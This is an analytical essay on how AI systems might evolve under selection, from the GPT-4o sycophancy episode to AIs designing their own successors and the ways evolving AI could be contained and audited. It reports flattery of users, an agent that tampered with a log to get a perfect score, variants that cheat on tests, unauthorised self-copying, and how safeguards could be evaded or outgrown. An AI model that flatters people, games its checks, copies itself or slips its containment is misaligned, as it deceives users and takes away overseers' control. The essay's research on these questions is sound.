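GPT-4o, which was the main model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT for over a year, helps show who holds which power. OpenAI twice withdrew something that some of its users liked.

| Date | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2025 | OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users | OpenAI, partly on users' ratings |
| 28 April 2025 | OpenAI began restoring the earlier version | OpenAI, after public complaints |
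| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| Within days | GPT-4o returned for paying users | OpenAI, after users campaigned for it |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite another campaign | OpenAI |

OpenAI published an account of the April failure on 2 May 2025. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company thought had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and went ahead. Users' approval across many conversations had helped to produce a trait that many of them disliked once they recognised it.

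This part of the case fits Boudry's picture of breeding, with a breeder who measured the wrong thing. It also shows that Boudry can't rely on customers to choose well just because they are human. The same people who complained about the flattery may have rated flattering answers highly a few days earlier, when they judged them one at a time.

The later campaigns were about GPT-4o as a whole, and the withdrawn April version never came back. Many campaigners valued the model's warmth, and some described its removal as the loss of a companion. In August 2025 they changed the company's mind. In January 2026, when OpenAI announced the final removal, it said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure understates the demand somewhat, because by then people had to pay to choose it at all. But the campaigners could only ask. OpenAI had never published the weights,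 so no user could keep a copy running, and the model's persistence in ChatGPT depended on the company at every step. (The announcement left access for outside software unchanged, so GPT-4o did not end everywhere that day.)

If the weights had been public, the February decision would have ended only one supplier's service. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are right that this difference matters. Hendrycks gets some support from the way GPT-4o's warmth carried over to later models. OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer a week after its launch, while reporting no rise in sycophancy in its internal tests, and later said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Warmth isn't flattery, and the company carried it over knowingly. But someone who tracked only GPT-4o would conclude that its appeal to users stopped mattering in February 2026, although part of that appeal had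 already passed to its successors.

### Personas that pass between users

The most plausible candidates for selection that nobody directs are chatbot personas and the texts that elicit them, rather than whole models. During 2025, chatbot users, many of them on GPT-4o, began posting conversations in which the chatbot claimed to have awakened and talked at length about spirals and recursion. Some also posted texts, often written by the chatbot, that were meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chatbots. A reader who pasted one into a chatbot might get a similar persona, which might write a new text to share.

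If it works as described, this loop meets Lewontin's conditions. The texts vary, new ones resemble the ones that prompted them, and people repost some more than others. People do all the pasting, so Boudry could call them breeders too. But a user who shares a text because it moved them isn't comparing it with alternatives and can't see which texts are becoming common, so the process is more like the spread of a chain letter than like breeding. A text can also spread without being written to spread. If developers trained their chatbots not to manipulate people, sincere and touching texts that readers happened to share would still spread more than others.

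The evidence that such selection has taken place is weak. It consists mostly of public posts that a few observers collected by hand, which leaves out people who pasted in a text and saw no effect. The similarity between personas may also have a simpler explanation. Thousands of people were talking to the same model, and if that model drifted towards spirals in long, intimate conversations, the same persona would have appeared in many of them without spreading between users.

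To separate the two explanations, a researcher could paste the shared texts into fresh accounts and compare the results with those from equally long and mystical texts that nobody had shared. For the texts to keep spreading, each one posted must also lead, on average, to more than one further post. If 500 people read a text, 1 percent of them paste it in, and 15 percent of those post a new one, each text leads to an average of 0.75 new posts and the chain dies out. A version that got 30 percent to post would lead to 1.5 and spread. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

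Platforms that rank posts by engagement could push such a chain over the threshold. *The sterile society* argues that AI tools adjust their own standards of success to what users do, so engaging posts, successful prompts and widely shared AI text become the material for the next round. The argument is theoretical, but it describes a process in which a company that owns the ranking may not know what it is spreading.

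### Can the choosers see the trait, and can they end it?

Much of the dispute over markets is about whether to call scattered human choices "breeding." It would help more to settle it to establish whether the people choosing can see the trait that is spreading, and whether any of them can stop it. In April 2025, OpenAI could withdraw the update that made its model flatter users within days, but it did not see the problem in time. When someone alters a published model for crime, anyone who tests it can see what it does, but nobody can recall it.

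An experiment could test whether flattery spreads because users can't see it. A company could show half of its users how often each model agrees with false statements, then compare which models the two halves choose. If informed users switched away from flattering models, the trait had been spreading because it was hidden. If they stayed, they wanted the flattery, which would fit Boudry's account of many breeders.

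Answering the question about ending requires records of what happens after release. Researchers could take an open-weight model from which the developer had removed some behaviour, follow its versions through several rounds of modification, and count how often the behaviour returned, weighting each version by how much it was used. If the behaviour returned only among people who sought it out, that would be breeding by someone other than the developer. If it also became more common among users who had chosen a version for its speed or low price, that would support Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's case for selection that nobody directs. Neither Boudry's essays nor the July reply contains such a count.

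## When an AI experiments on its own successors

A single powerful AI could design variants of itself, test them, and hand control to the best one, without any person judging the results. This is the opposite extreme from a market, which has many choosers and nobody in charge. The process starts as directed search, because the AI choosing among the variants isn't one of them. But once a variant takes over, it becomes the next evaluator, and its criteria for a successor become the standard.

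### Why it would need trials at all

An AI that can design its successor may still not be able to predict how the successor will behave. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that some systems are *computationally irreducible*, which means that finding out what they will do takes about as much work as running them step by step.

His examples include rows of black and white cells that all change together by a fixed rule. In rule 90, a cell turns black only when exactly one of its two neighbours was black. If the row starts with one black cell, a short formula gives the colour of any cell after any number of steps. Rule 30 is barely more complicated. A cell turns black only when exactly one of two conditions holds: (1) its left neighbour was black, or (2) the cell itself or its right neighbour was black. Starting from one black cell, the middle cell goes black,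 black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and Wolfram found no way to get its millionth colour without working through the steps. His claim about rule 30 rests on that failure, not on a proof that no shortcut exists.

A successor could be irreducible in some respects and predictable in others. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* contrasts a gas, whose pressure physicists can calculate without tracking its molecules, with three orbiting bodies, whose motion is hard to forecast because small errors in the model grow until the forecast is useless. An AI might be able to prove that its successor will never use more than a certain amount of memory, but still have to run the successor to learn what it writes in its thousandth conversation.

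The AI could also limit itself to successors it can analyse. According to *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), a self-modifying system that aims to stay close to its present state would tend to keep its workings simple enough for its own search methods to handle. The argument depends on possible designs forming a compact, convex space, which roughly means that designs between two workable ones also work. Programs fit this assumption badly because one wrong character can break them. An AI that kept to analysable designs would also miss any better ones it couldn't analyse.

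A powerful AI would probably have to run many of its variants, but it would not have to let them reproduce. To see how a successor behaves over a million steps, the AI can load a copy from a stored file, run it, record the result and delete the copy. It can also start 1,000 copies from the same file to see how the successor behaves in 1,000 different situations. Because the AI starts every copy, the successor doesn't need to be able to start copies itself.

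The exception is an experiment on self-copying. To learn whether a population like Tierra's will produce parasites, an experimenter may have to let the programs copy themselves. Even then, the copying can take place inside a simulated memory, and the experimenter can keep the records and delete every program at the end.

### Selection inside the designer

Many trials don't have to take place in the world, as the psychologist Donald Campbell explained in *Evolutionary Epistemology* (1974). An animal that had to try every path with its own body would often die of its mistakes, but sight lets it reject some paths without taking them. Campbell used the term *vicarious selectors* for internal tests like this, which take the place of a harsher external test such as survival. Similarly, the philosopher Karl Popper wrote in *Objective Knowledge* (1972) that scientists try to let their false theories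 die in their place, whereas an animal that holds a false belief dies with it.

An AI could put its designs through several such tests. Suppose 100 of its 10,000 candidates are good. A quick estimate passes 90 percent of the good designs and 1 percent of the bad, which leaves 90 good and 99 bad. If a simulation has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the estimate's, it leaves 81 good designs and about one bad one. The AI would then have a nearly all-good set of designs before any variant acts in the world.

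These tests are useful only while their results match what they are meant to indicate. Sweetness used to be a good sign of energy in food, but an artificial sweetener tastes sweet and supplies almost none. Likewise, if conditions change after the AI has built its simulation, designs that no longer work may still pass in it. A second simulation built on the same assumptions won't reveal the problem. At some point the AI has to compare its predictions with what actually happens, so the final test is still in the real world.

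That test does not have to be open selection, however. When a bridge collapses, engineers can use the evidence to correct their calculations and decide what to build next. An AI can learn from a failed prototype in the same way, without any need for the prototypes to reproduce.

If the AI's own standards are fatally wrong, its environment may destroy the AI itself rather than one of its prototypes. If there is only one AI, this still isn't natural selection, because no better variant survives to replace it. A lone AI can discard failed theories one after another, as Popper's scientist does, but it may never test the standard it uses to judge them.

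### What gets lost at each handover

Suppose an AI judges its variants by 1,000 separate standards, and each standard has a 1 percent chance of disappearing for good whenever a successor takes over as evaluator. Each successor keeps about 99 percent of its predecessor's standards, but about half of the original standards are gone after 69 handovers, and only about 37 percent (0.99¹⁰⁰) remain after 100.

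| Loss at each handover | Left after 100 handovers | Left after 1,000 handovers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

This *evaluator drift* depends on the number of handovers rather than on the time they take. An AI that replaced itself every week would reach 100 handovers in less than two years.

The calculation assumes that lost standards never come back. If each handover instead makes a standard 1 percent stricter or laxer at random, many of the changes cancel, and after 100 handovers the standard is typically only about 10 percent off. But selection can push the changes in one direction. For example, an AI in a hurry might prefer the successor that finishes its tests soonest, and a successor that checks fewer things would finish sooner.

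Comparing each successor only with its immediate predecessor doesn't catch a gradual loss of standards. If each successor loses 1 percent of its predecessor's standards and the AI accepts any that keeps at least 98 percent, every successor passes. The third would fail if the AI compared it with the original, because only about 97 percent of the original standards remain.

The AI could go further and use the original evaluator, unchanged, to judge every generation. Freezing the evaluator keeps it from drifting but also from learning. If it started with the wrong target, as in Lo and Zhao's model, a longer search only brings the variants closer to that target. The evaluator may also be unable to judge abilities that no variant had when the AI froze it.

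A frozen evaluator also leaves its flaws open to every new variant. Suppose one variant in 10,000 happens to exploit a flaw that the evaluator can't detect. With 100 variants per generation, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one has done so within 100 generations. An evaluator that learned from the first case could repair the flaw, while the frozen one would give the next cheat the same high mark. (Harris's locked copies have a related limitation, since they preserve a program by stopping it from designing anything new.)

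One compromise is to freeze the aim and let the AI improve its measurements. A goal of using less electricity can stay the same while the meters get better. This is harder when the aim depends on ideas that change as the AI learns. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that a goal usually refers to other concepts, so it's unclear what happens to the goal if those concepts change meaning. An AI told to preserve democracy might keep that wording but come to count something quite different as democracy.

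### One AI in charge

When AIs compete, one that takes the time to test its successors may fall behind one that doesn't. Some writers therefore argue that a single power without rivals could keep the search under control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this case for people and for *uploads*, human minds that run as software, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so if those that gave up play, or even consciousness, worked more efficiently, they could come to outnumber the rest.

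Bostrom considers two ways to prevent this. The first is to stop such variants from arising. Error correction and repeated checks could make copying mistakes negligible, but unexpected traits could still come from combining mental modules, adding abilities, or learning. Preventing those too might require a completely static society, which Bostrom thinks undesirable in itself.

The second is to use laws, taxes and subsidies to change which variants succeed. Suppose the efficient type grows by 10 percent a year and the type that people value grows by 4 percent. While the two are equally numerous, a tax that moves 3 percentage points of growth from the first to the second makes both grow by 7 percent, and neither displaces the other. The government has changed the fitness of both types without choosing individual variants.

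A local government that tried to control evolution would weaken itself against less scrupulous rivals unless the policy also made it more productive. Selection would then return among governments. Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton* could control evolution for long. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its supremacy from inside or outside. He doesn't think a singleton would have to ban experiments, since it could step in later if one went badly.

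This argument removes one reason for an AI that designs its successors to cut trials short. But it doesn't show that the AI has good standards, and handing over to a successor means giving up the power to step in later. If the AI keeps that power, the successor is still on trial, with the AI as its evaluator.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how a single system might run the trials. It discusses emulations, the same kind of software mind as Bostrom's uploads. Shulman's earlier talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), extends the idea to intelligent programs in general. A *superorganism* is a group of related copies that are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. It could train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, use the best performers to build a template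 for the next generation, and delete the rest. Its members could also avoid making too many copies, even if no law limited them.

Working copies could return to a saved state after a short time, before experience changed their values. If each copy has a 0.1 percent chance per hour of such a change, 0.1 percent of copies will have changed after one hour and 63 percent after 1,000 hours. Deleting every copy after an hour prevents these changes from building up, much as rebuilding each round from an archive does with self-copiers.

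But resetting prevents drift only while the template stays the same. When the superorganism makes its best performers into a new template, it also keeps whatever else changed in them. Designing successors means changing the template, so resetting doesn't prevent drift from one template to the next.

Shulman also allows for more than one superorganism. He expects competition to favour superorganisms over self-concerned individuals, so the search could be directed within each superorganism while open selection continued among them. He thinks they could combine into a singleton by setting up joint teams of inspectors. He warns that the same methods could produce a permanent totalitarian state, so he doesn't treat stability as good in itself.

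*AGI and Lock-in* makes the most detailed case for stability. Finnveden and colleagues argue that once AI can do everything people can, a dominant institution could preserve its goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim only that this is feasible, and they assume the institution starts with AIs that share its goals. They accept that digital error correction protects stored goals but doesn't stop goals from changing as an AI learns.

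The proposed solution combines a frozen evaluator with new information. For a difficult decision, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original AI and tells it only what it needs to know. Other fresh copies get different summaries, or the same arguments in a different order. If their verdicts depend on the order, something may be wrong. Another warning sign is when a fresh copy hears an accurate summary of what a more experienced AI wants and is confident that the plan breaks a rule the fresh copy never wanted broken.

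Using several judges can greatly reduce random mistakes. If three copies each have a 1 percent chance of losing a standard at a handover, and the majority decides, the chance of losing it falls to about 0.03 percent. After 100 handovers, about 97 percent of the standards remain, compared with 37 percent with a single judge. This assumes that the copies make mistakes independently, but copies of one original share its blind spots.

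The scheme works less well when the institution wants to improve its AIs. Tests are more reliable when the tester is at least as capable as the AI it tests. Finnveden and colleagues point out that this would always be true if the institution never improved its technology. If it does improve its technology, they suggest making each new AI only slightly stronger than the individual testers and using many testers at once.

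Smaller steps mean more handovers, though. Suppose ability has a single numerical measure and the institution wants to increase it tenfold. This takes 48 handovers in steps of 5 percent and 232 in steps of 1 percent. If each handover loses 1 percent of the standards regardless of step size, about 62 percent of them remain after 48 handovers and 10 percent after 232. Small steps help only if they also reduce the loss at each handover. The case for lasting control is therefore much stronger for an AI that has stopped designing better successors than for one that continues.

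### Trials with money and time

A successor that will one day run factories for years may behave differently there than in an hour-long test. To find out, the AI might have to give the successor money, equipment and freedom to act for a long time.

Running many copies at once can replace some of this. If a fault occurs at random about once in ten years of operation, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of 30 copies running for a year each will show it. But if the fault appears only after a successor has spent ten years building up knowledge or contacts, none of those 30 copies will show it. A simulation might cover the ten years faster, but it would have to predict how people and other machines would respond.

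A successor might also behave well until it sees a signal that its tester can't imitate. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the factors of a very large number, which may be practically impossible to find but are quick to check. An AI that doesn't know the factors can't include them in a test. The institution could instead inspect the successor's internal workings, or supervise it whenever it meets a kind of input that nobody could have tested.

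These examples support long trials, and probably some trials with real resources. They don't show that the variants must control their own reproduction. The AI can give a variant a budget, let it run a workshop for five years, and then decide for itself whether to build another like it. But a successor that can rent servers may be able to start copies of itself before the trial is over, so the evaluator's control over reproduction becomes less certain as the trial becomes more realistic. The AI may then have to accept a less informative trial to keep the power to end it.

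### Errors that the evaluator can't see

An evaluator can also keep itself from discovering its own mistakes. Suppose an AI wrongly believes that successors with large memories are unreliable and rejects them all. Its records will contain only successors with small memories, so they can't show that the belief is wrong. A competitor with a different belief might build successors with large memories and do better. On this argument, only open competition reliably exposes an evaluator's errors.

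*The Trap of Presumed Equivalence* (2024) makes a stronger claim, that evolution works best when nobody outside constrains variation or selection. Whether that is true depends on what "works best" means. The remnants in the shared memory spread without being tested, but a designer who wants sorting gains nothing by dropping the requirement to sort.

An AI can expose a factual mistake without open selection, while still deciding what to copy. It could build a random sample of the successors it would normally reject. If 1 percent of them are better than those it keeps, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of these better successors. The AI could also run several evaluators with different beliefs and compare their choices on the same task. Self-play also provides strong opponents, though within fixed rules.

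Sampling doesn't help if the AI is wrong about what "better" means, because it will misjudge the sample too. Open competition doesn't fix this either, since it only shows which variants spread. An independent person or AI that could examine the results and object would be more useful. The risk of hidden errors is therefore a good reason not to rely on a *sole* evaluator, but it doesn't justify letting the variants select themselves.

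In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson (2011) raises a different problem for a superorganism built from one template: copies that adapt to different jobs may have no easy way to merge what they have learned. Suppose a generalist scores 80 on each of five tasks, while each of five specialists scores 95 on its own task and 50 on the others. Each specialist averages only 59, so an evaluator that keeps the variant with the highest average will keep the generalist, which scores 15 points lower on every task than the specialist in that task.

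The AI could keep all five specialists in an archive with a separate place for each task. But it would then have five lineages, whose values may change independently as they adapt to their work. Hanson thinks that detecting and removing the resulting differences in values might take a lot of resources. An AI that designs its successors may therefore have to choose between a narrower search and more drift in values, even if it has no rivals.

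### Selection among an AI's own parts

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen doubt that even a lone AI could keep selection under control, because they think selection would operate among the AI's own parts. In their theory, *substrate-needs convergence*, parts that happen to promote their own survival become more common, whatever goals the AI has. *The Convergent Dynamic We Missed* contrasts this with the better-known idea that an AI would seek resources because they help with almost any goal. According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the theory applies to AI systems that form machine ecosystems able to maintain themselves without people.

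*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* sets out the argument in nine steps. These are the ones that concern control:

1. No system can fully sense, predict or influence its surroundings.
2. A machine that repairs, upgrades or copies itself causes effects that it can't foresee.
3. As a result, some of its parts eventually act in ways that favour growth more than the AI intended.
4. Selection favours those parts over the ones that serve the AI's original goals.
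5. Preserving the original goals against this pressure takes more control than any system can have.

The remaining steps in the argument are that machines need physical conditions that harm living things, and that machines would outcompete living things. The conclusion is that the AI would eventually destroy all biological life, even if it started with goals people approve of.

Ellen gives several reasons for the fifth step in *The Control Problem*. Monitoring all the effects of one piece of code requires several other pieces, which have side effects of their own. Checking also takes time, during which the effects may spread. The monitor can't simulate everything a new part will do without running it together with the parts it connects to. This last reason is close to Wolfram's, but here it is a problem for the AI, because the trial that reveals a harmful effect may also cause it.

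The first two steps are hardly in dispute. Bostrom also thinks that error correction can nearly eliminate copying mistakes, while learning and new combinations still produce surprises, as do Finnveden and colleagues. The disagreement is over the fifth step. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* leaves its proof aside and argues only that the conclusion is plausible, not likely. A commenter on it objects that small errors don't have to add up to a breakdown, since people, despite their limitations, run many systems that very rarely fail.

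*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) helps to separate two claims that the fifth step treats as one. It agrees that absolute control is impossible, because no system can respond to everything its environment might do. But a shepherd with a dog can move a herd without directly controlling each sheep at every moment. Similarly, a monitor might keep an AI's parts working together without preventing every fault.

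The monitor can miss many individual copies and still keep an unauthorized line from growing for long, provided each part leaves fewer than one copy on average before the monitor removes it. Suppose a part starts copying itself without permission and leaves an average of 0.9 copies before it is removed. If those copies also leave an average of 0.9 each, and so on, the line dies out after producing an average total of ten parts, counting the first. With an average of 0.5 copies, the total is two.

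Landry and Ellen reasonably answer that the copying rate won't stay at 0.9. A monitor that removes the faults it recognises leaves the others to spread, as weeders left the barnyard grass that looked like rice. Each of the ten parts could also introduce a change that makes the next copy harder to detect. So the monitor has to keep the average copying rate below one for every kind of part that appears, including kinds that are new to it.

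How long an AI can keep control depends on how often it produces a new kind of part that it can't hold back. If one new kind in a million is like this, an AI that produces 1,000 new kinds a year would take an average of 1,000 years to produce the first. An AI that produces 100 million a year would produce about 100 such kinds every year. These rates are invented, and the nine steps contain no real ones, so the argument doesn't establish whether control would fail within a year or last longer than the Earth.

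In an exchange below *The Control Problem*, a critic suggests that a sole AI that wanted people to survive would notice the danger and steer away from it. Ellen replies that this assumes more control than the AI could have, according to the argument. The critic is right that an AI could respond to selection, for example by making fewer new parts, resetting them more often, or stopping its search for better successors. But noticing the danger doesn't guarantee that these measures would be enough, and if the AI tried to stay in control by no longer designing successors, it would give up the improvements the trials were meant to produce.

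## Limiting and auditing reproduction

An experimenter who wants to continue a search without losing control of reproduction can make all copies in one place, set how much computing each variant gets, shut down the rejected ones, keep variants from communicating, and hold back some tests. The order matters because the later measures help little if variants can already copy themselves elsewhere. Each measure makes the search slower or narrower.

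### One place where copies are made

Central copying prevents variants from multiplying without the evaluator's approval. *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) proposes it for evolving physical robots. Robots would reproduce only in a reproduction centre, where 3D printers and assembly arms build the offspring. The staff would know how many robots exist, could cap the number built per day, and could test each new robot before letting it out. They could also check a robot's digital specification and delete it before the centre builds the robot. A kill switch would halt all reproduction.

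The cap protects against what Eiben and colleagues call multiplication risk, in which a swarm of individually harmless robots uses up space, energy or raw materials. Testing newborns helps with maladaptation risk, such as robots dismantling houses for their stones. Neither measure does much about domination risk, in which robots gradually take over people's decisions because the robots make better ones.

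For software, the centre can be a program that holds a signing key. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of the key can produce, and any change to the signed file makes the signature invalid. Computers that run only signed versions will refuse a variant that the program never approved or that has changed since approval. But this protects only the computers that check signatures. If the experimenter is an AI, a person or a separate program should hold the key.

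Inspecting every variant before admitting it creates a queue. If each inspection takes 10 minutes, one inspector can admit at most 144 variants a day. A search that generates 10,000 a day would need 70 inspectors or would have to discard most variants unseen. Variants also can't adapt on the spot, an ability that was part of the appeal of evolving robots for mines or other planets. In 2012, Eiben and colleagues pointed out that isolating an evolving population would rule out some uses, such as medical robots inside the body.

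Robots might also find a way to reproduce outside the centre. Eiben and colleagues think this is very unlikely, but they suggest controlling the supply of an ingredient that every working robot needs.

### Computing, deletion and communication

For AI, that ingredient is computing power. If the central program gives each variant a fixed amount, and variants have no money or cloud passwords, none can persist by earning or stealing more. Without these limits, a variant's survival can depend more on its skill at acquiring resources than on its score, as it did among the programs that rented their own servers.

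Giving every variant the same amount of computing time penalises slow starters. Suppose an experimenter has 1,000 hours of computing and gives 100 variants 10 hours each. The experimenter would reject a variant that needed 30 hours to take the lead. Trying 20 fewer variants would free 200 hours, enough to give ten promising ones another 20 hours each and find some of the slow starters.

Ending a rejected variant means stopping every running copy and cancelling its passwords, which prevents leftover copies from multiplying later. This is easier if the host computer stops each copy after a set time, such as an hour, unless the central program renews it, because nobody then has to hunt for forgotten copies. Ending variants can weaken the search by removing odd, low-scoring ones that might have led to better ones, as two ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent did. The experimenter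 can avoid most of this loss by storing the rejected variant's file where only the central program can start it.

Eiben and colleagues distinguish a kill switch from a freeze switch, which stops the evolution but keeps the population working. A company whose customers rely on its agents may hesitate to shut them all down, but could freeze their evolution at the first sign of trouble.

People may also not want to use the switch. Eiben and colleagues warn that robots could evolve big eyes or appealing sounds, and that people who grow fond of them might give them extra energy or refuse to turn them off. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o in August 2025 because users were attached to it. It therefore helps to set the conditions for a shutdown in advance and to leave the decision to someone who doesn't use the system. *Robot Evolution* also asks whether ending an evolved population would be more like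 switching off a machine or killing a living being, and accepts that the answer could limit which controls people are willing to use.

Keeping variants from communicating stops a trick that one variant discovers from spreading to the others. Suppose one variant in 1,000 discovers how to cheat on a test. Among 100 isolated variants, the average number of cheaters is 0.1. If all 100 share what they find on a message board and use it, the chance that at least one discovers the trick is about 9.5 percent, but then all 100 cheat, so the average rises to about 9.5.

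Isolation also prevents inheritance by unintended routes. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) let small language models reproduce in a sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted code. The models had no network access and couldn't read one another's directories, so offspring couldn't copy their parents' files.

Isolating variants prevents them from combining their discoveries. If ten of them find different improvements in the same round and the search builds on only one variant, it has to find the other nine improvements again. The central program can recover some of them by merging code from several winners, as genetic algorithms do, and it can inspect what it merges. But measuring how well agents work in a team requires letting them communicate.

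### Tests that the search never uses

Held-back tests can reveal variants that have adapted to the tests instead of the job, like Ofria's organisms, which copied slowly only while the system was measuring them. Holding tests back also makes the ranking during the search less accurate. If the experimenter holds back 20 of 100 equally informative tasks, the random error in each variant's score grows by about 12 percent.

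Held-back tests also become less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a variant that is no better than its parent has a 5 percent chance of passing the final test by luck. If the experimenter submits such variants until one passes, the chance of a false success within 20 attempts is 64 percent. Used this way, the final test becomes part of the search. It works best when the experimenter runs it only on the few variants meant for release, with new tasks each time. Even then, like any test of behaviour, it can miss rare failures.

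### From safeguards to an audit

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, propose three kinds of intervention: restricting which AIs can replicate, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing what selection rewards so that deceptive or uncontrollable AIs do worse. People can restrict replication by controlling copying centrally, allotting computing and deleting variants. Changing what selection rewards mostly means choosing better evaluators. Treating variants as genetic material extends the search for what needs guarding to adapters (small add-on files that change a model's behaviour), fine-tuned versions and merged models. A developer who secured the full model but let agents swap adapters would leave much of what the agents inherit unguarded.

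These controls should be in place before AI becomes very intelligent. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects without any intelligence.

Rana and Singh object that regulators can't apply such controls until they can tell which deployments need them. Existing frameworks mainly cover a model's capability and intended use, transparency, and human oversight. Rana and Singh propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" of the whole system around a model, to answer the question "Can this system become a lineage?"

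The table applies the assessment's five properties to a hypothetical company that runs 200 copies of a customer-service agent, one for each online shop it serves.

| Property | What counts | The company's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | The system starts new instances on its own | A company script starts a copy for each new shop, but each agent's cloud account could also rent a server and start one |
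| Persistence | Prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies carry over | A new copy receives the prompt and memory of the copy with the best ratings |
| Variation | Rewriting, fine-tuning, merging, making tools | Every copy rewrites its own prompt each week |
| Selection | Rewards, benchmarks, engagement, market performance, survival, evasion | Shoppers' ratings decide which copy serves as the template |
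| Access to an environment | Browsers, command lines, cloud resources, robots, institutional workflows | Browser, email and the cloud account |

Four of the properties are clearly present, and the cloud account could supply the fifth, autonomous replication. If the company takes away the agents' power to rent servers, it again decides which copies exist. But it would still be breeding agents for high ratings from shoppers, and might end up with agents that flatter shoppers or give refunds too freely.

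Rana and Singh would also require the developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering prompts, memory states, tool libraries, adapters, merges, reward models and deployment settings. Suppose several shops report refunds that nobody authorised. Using the records, the company traces the behaviour to a note that copy 17 saved in week 6 and 43 later copies inherited. It can withdraw those 44 copies and replace them with versions from before the note. Without records it would have to test all 200 copies or restart them all. Eiben and colleagues observe that engineers can log a robot population's whole family tree, and they want at least one person who understands the process to be answerable for what it produces. A good record would therefore also include who approved each version.

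An agent might stop reporting what it does, however. *Robot Evolution* suggests a compulsory recorder in every robot, like the flight recorder in an aeroplane. Rana and Singh ask for something similar in software, independent logging of high-risk tool calls, as one of their conditions for release. That would have stopped the Darwin Gödel Machine's node 114, which got its perfect score by tampering with a log that its own code produced. Their other conditions are:

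- no autonomous acquisition of cloud computing
- no unsupervised self-deployment
- signed variants that the developer can revoke
- execution in a sandbox
- shutdown tests, specified in advance, that check whether the agent still accepts correction in unfamiliar conditions

The invented company immediately fails the condition on cloud computing. Rana and Singh call these conditions thresholds, but most are yes-or-no rules. In their short letter, they don't specify how many of the five properties should trigger the rules, or how strong a selection pressure must be to count. Many ordinary products with a memory and user ratings would show some sign of persistence and selection. The assessment seems most useful for finding the property that an engineer can remove with the least disruption, which in this case is autonomous replication. To measure the strength of selection, an auditor could borrow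 the reversed-ranking test, which produces a number.

### Does containment breed resistance?

Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that any control over evolving AI would have the same effect unless it were 100 percent effective, because it would select most strongly for variants that get around it.

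How quickly this happens depends on the number of variants and how often they mutate. Biologists have built genetic kill switches into bacteria meant for release in fields. *Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria* concludes from mutation rates and population sizes that mutants in a field-sized population will almost certainly escape a single-gene switch. According to *From domination to partnership*, the best switch in laboratory tests lets through about one cell in 10¹¹. In a hypothetical release of 10¹⁴ cells, about 1,000 would still escape. A directed search has far fewer variants. If one in a million could get past a safeguard, a search with 10,000 variants would have about a 1 percent chance of producing one that does. These estimates assume blind mutation, but an AI that designs its successors and knows how the safeguard works could target its weak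 point.

An escape doesn't always lead to a takeover. *From domination to partnership* reports that in the few large field releases of engineered bacteria, the strains quickly declined or merged into the local community, with no sign of runaway spread. They had to compete with wild microbes that were well adapted to the soil. An AI copying itself across servers would face security software but perhaps few established rivals, so the bacterial record is only mildly reassuring.

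Resistance also develops only if survivors reproduce. If an experimenter catches some variants trying to escape, deletes them and breeds from the rest, the next generation may descend from variants that tried and weren't caught. Going back to an archived version from before the trait appeared avoids this, but loses everything the search has found since. Nobody can do that with a population in the wild, so the comparison with antibiotics is strongest there. In a controlled search, even imperfect inspections can work if they are frequent enough relative to copying.

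Boudry accepts that feral AIs would probably be very hard to eradicate, and he thinks someone will release one sooner or later, by accident or on purpose. But he expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe. His closest precedent is computer viruses. A new virus may outpace defenses for a while, and some viruses rewrite their own code to avoid detection, but defenders have always caught up long before every computer was infected, and after decades neither side has won. He would use docile AIs to hunt the feral ones, and he adds that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts.

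The history of computer viruses is good evidence that defenders can live with a threat they can't eliminate. It is weaker evidence about evolution, since most viruses don't evolve by themselves and people write the new ones. Human programmers are a tougher opponent than blind mutation, as Boudry could answer, but they work at human speed, which gives defenders time to respond. An AI that redesigned its own copies might not give them that time. Boudry sees an existential risk only if a rogue AI improved so fast that nobody could react, which he considers very implausible. A parasite that wiped out its only host would have died out too, so the parasites we can study are the ones that didn't wipe out their hosts.

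Müller, Steels and Szathmáry worry more about competition for resources than about deliberate attack. They argue that because AIs and people depend on some of the same resources, an efficient self-replicator would sooner or later divert what people need to survive. For now, such an AI would also depend on people to keep power stations and data centres running, which supports Boudry's comparison with parasites. This dependence gives people some protection, but it would weaken as machines took over the maintenance.

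### How near present systems are

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues cite one finding that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so, and another that AI systems have made unauthorised copies of themselves. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that test agents meant to be isolated had communicated with one another.

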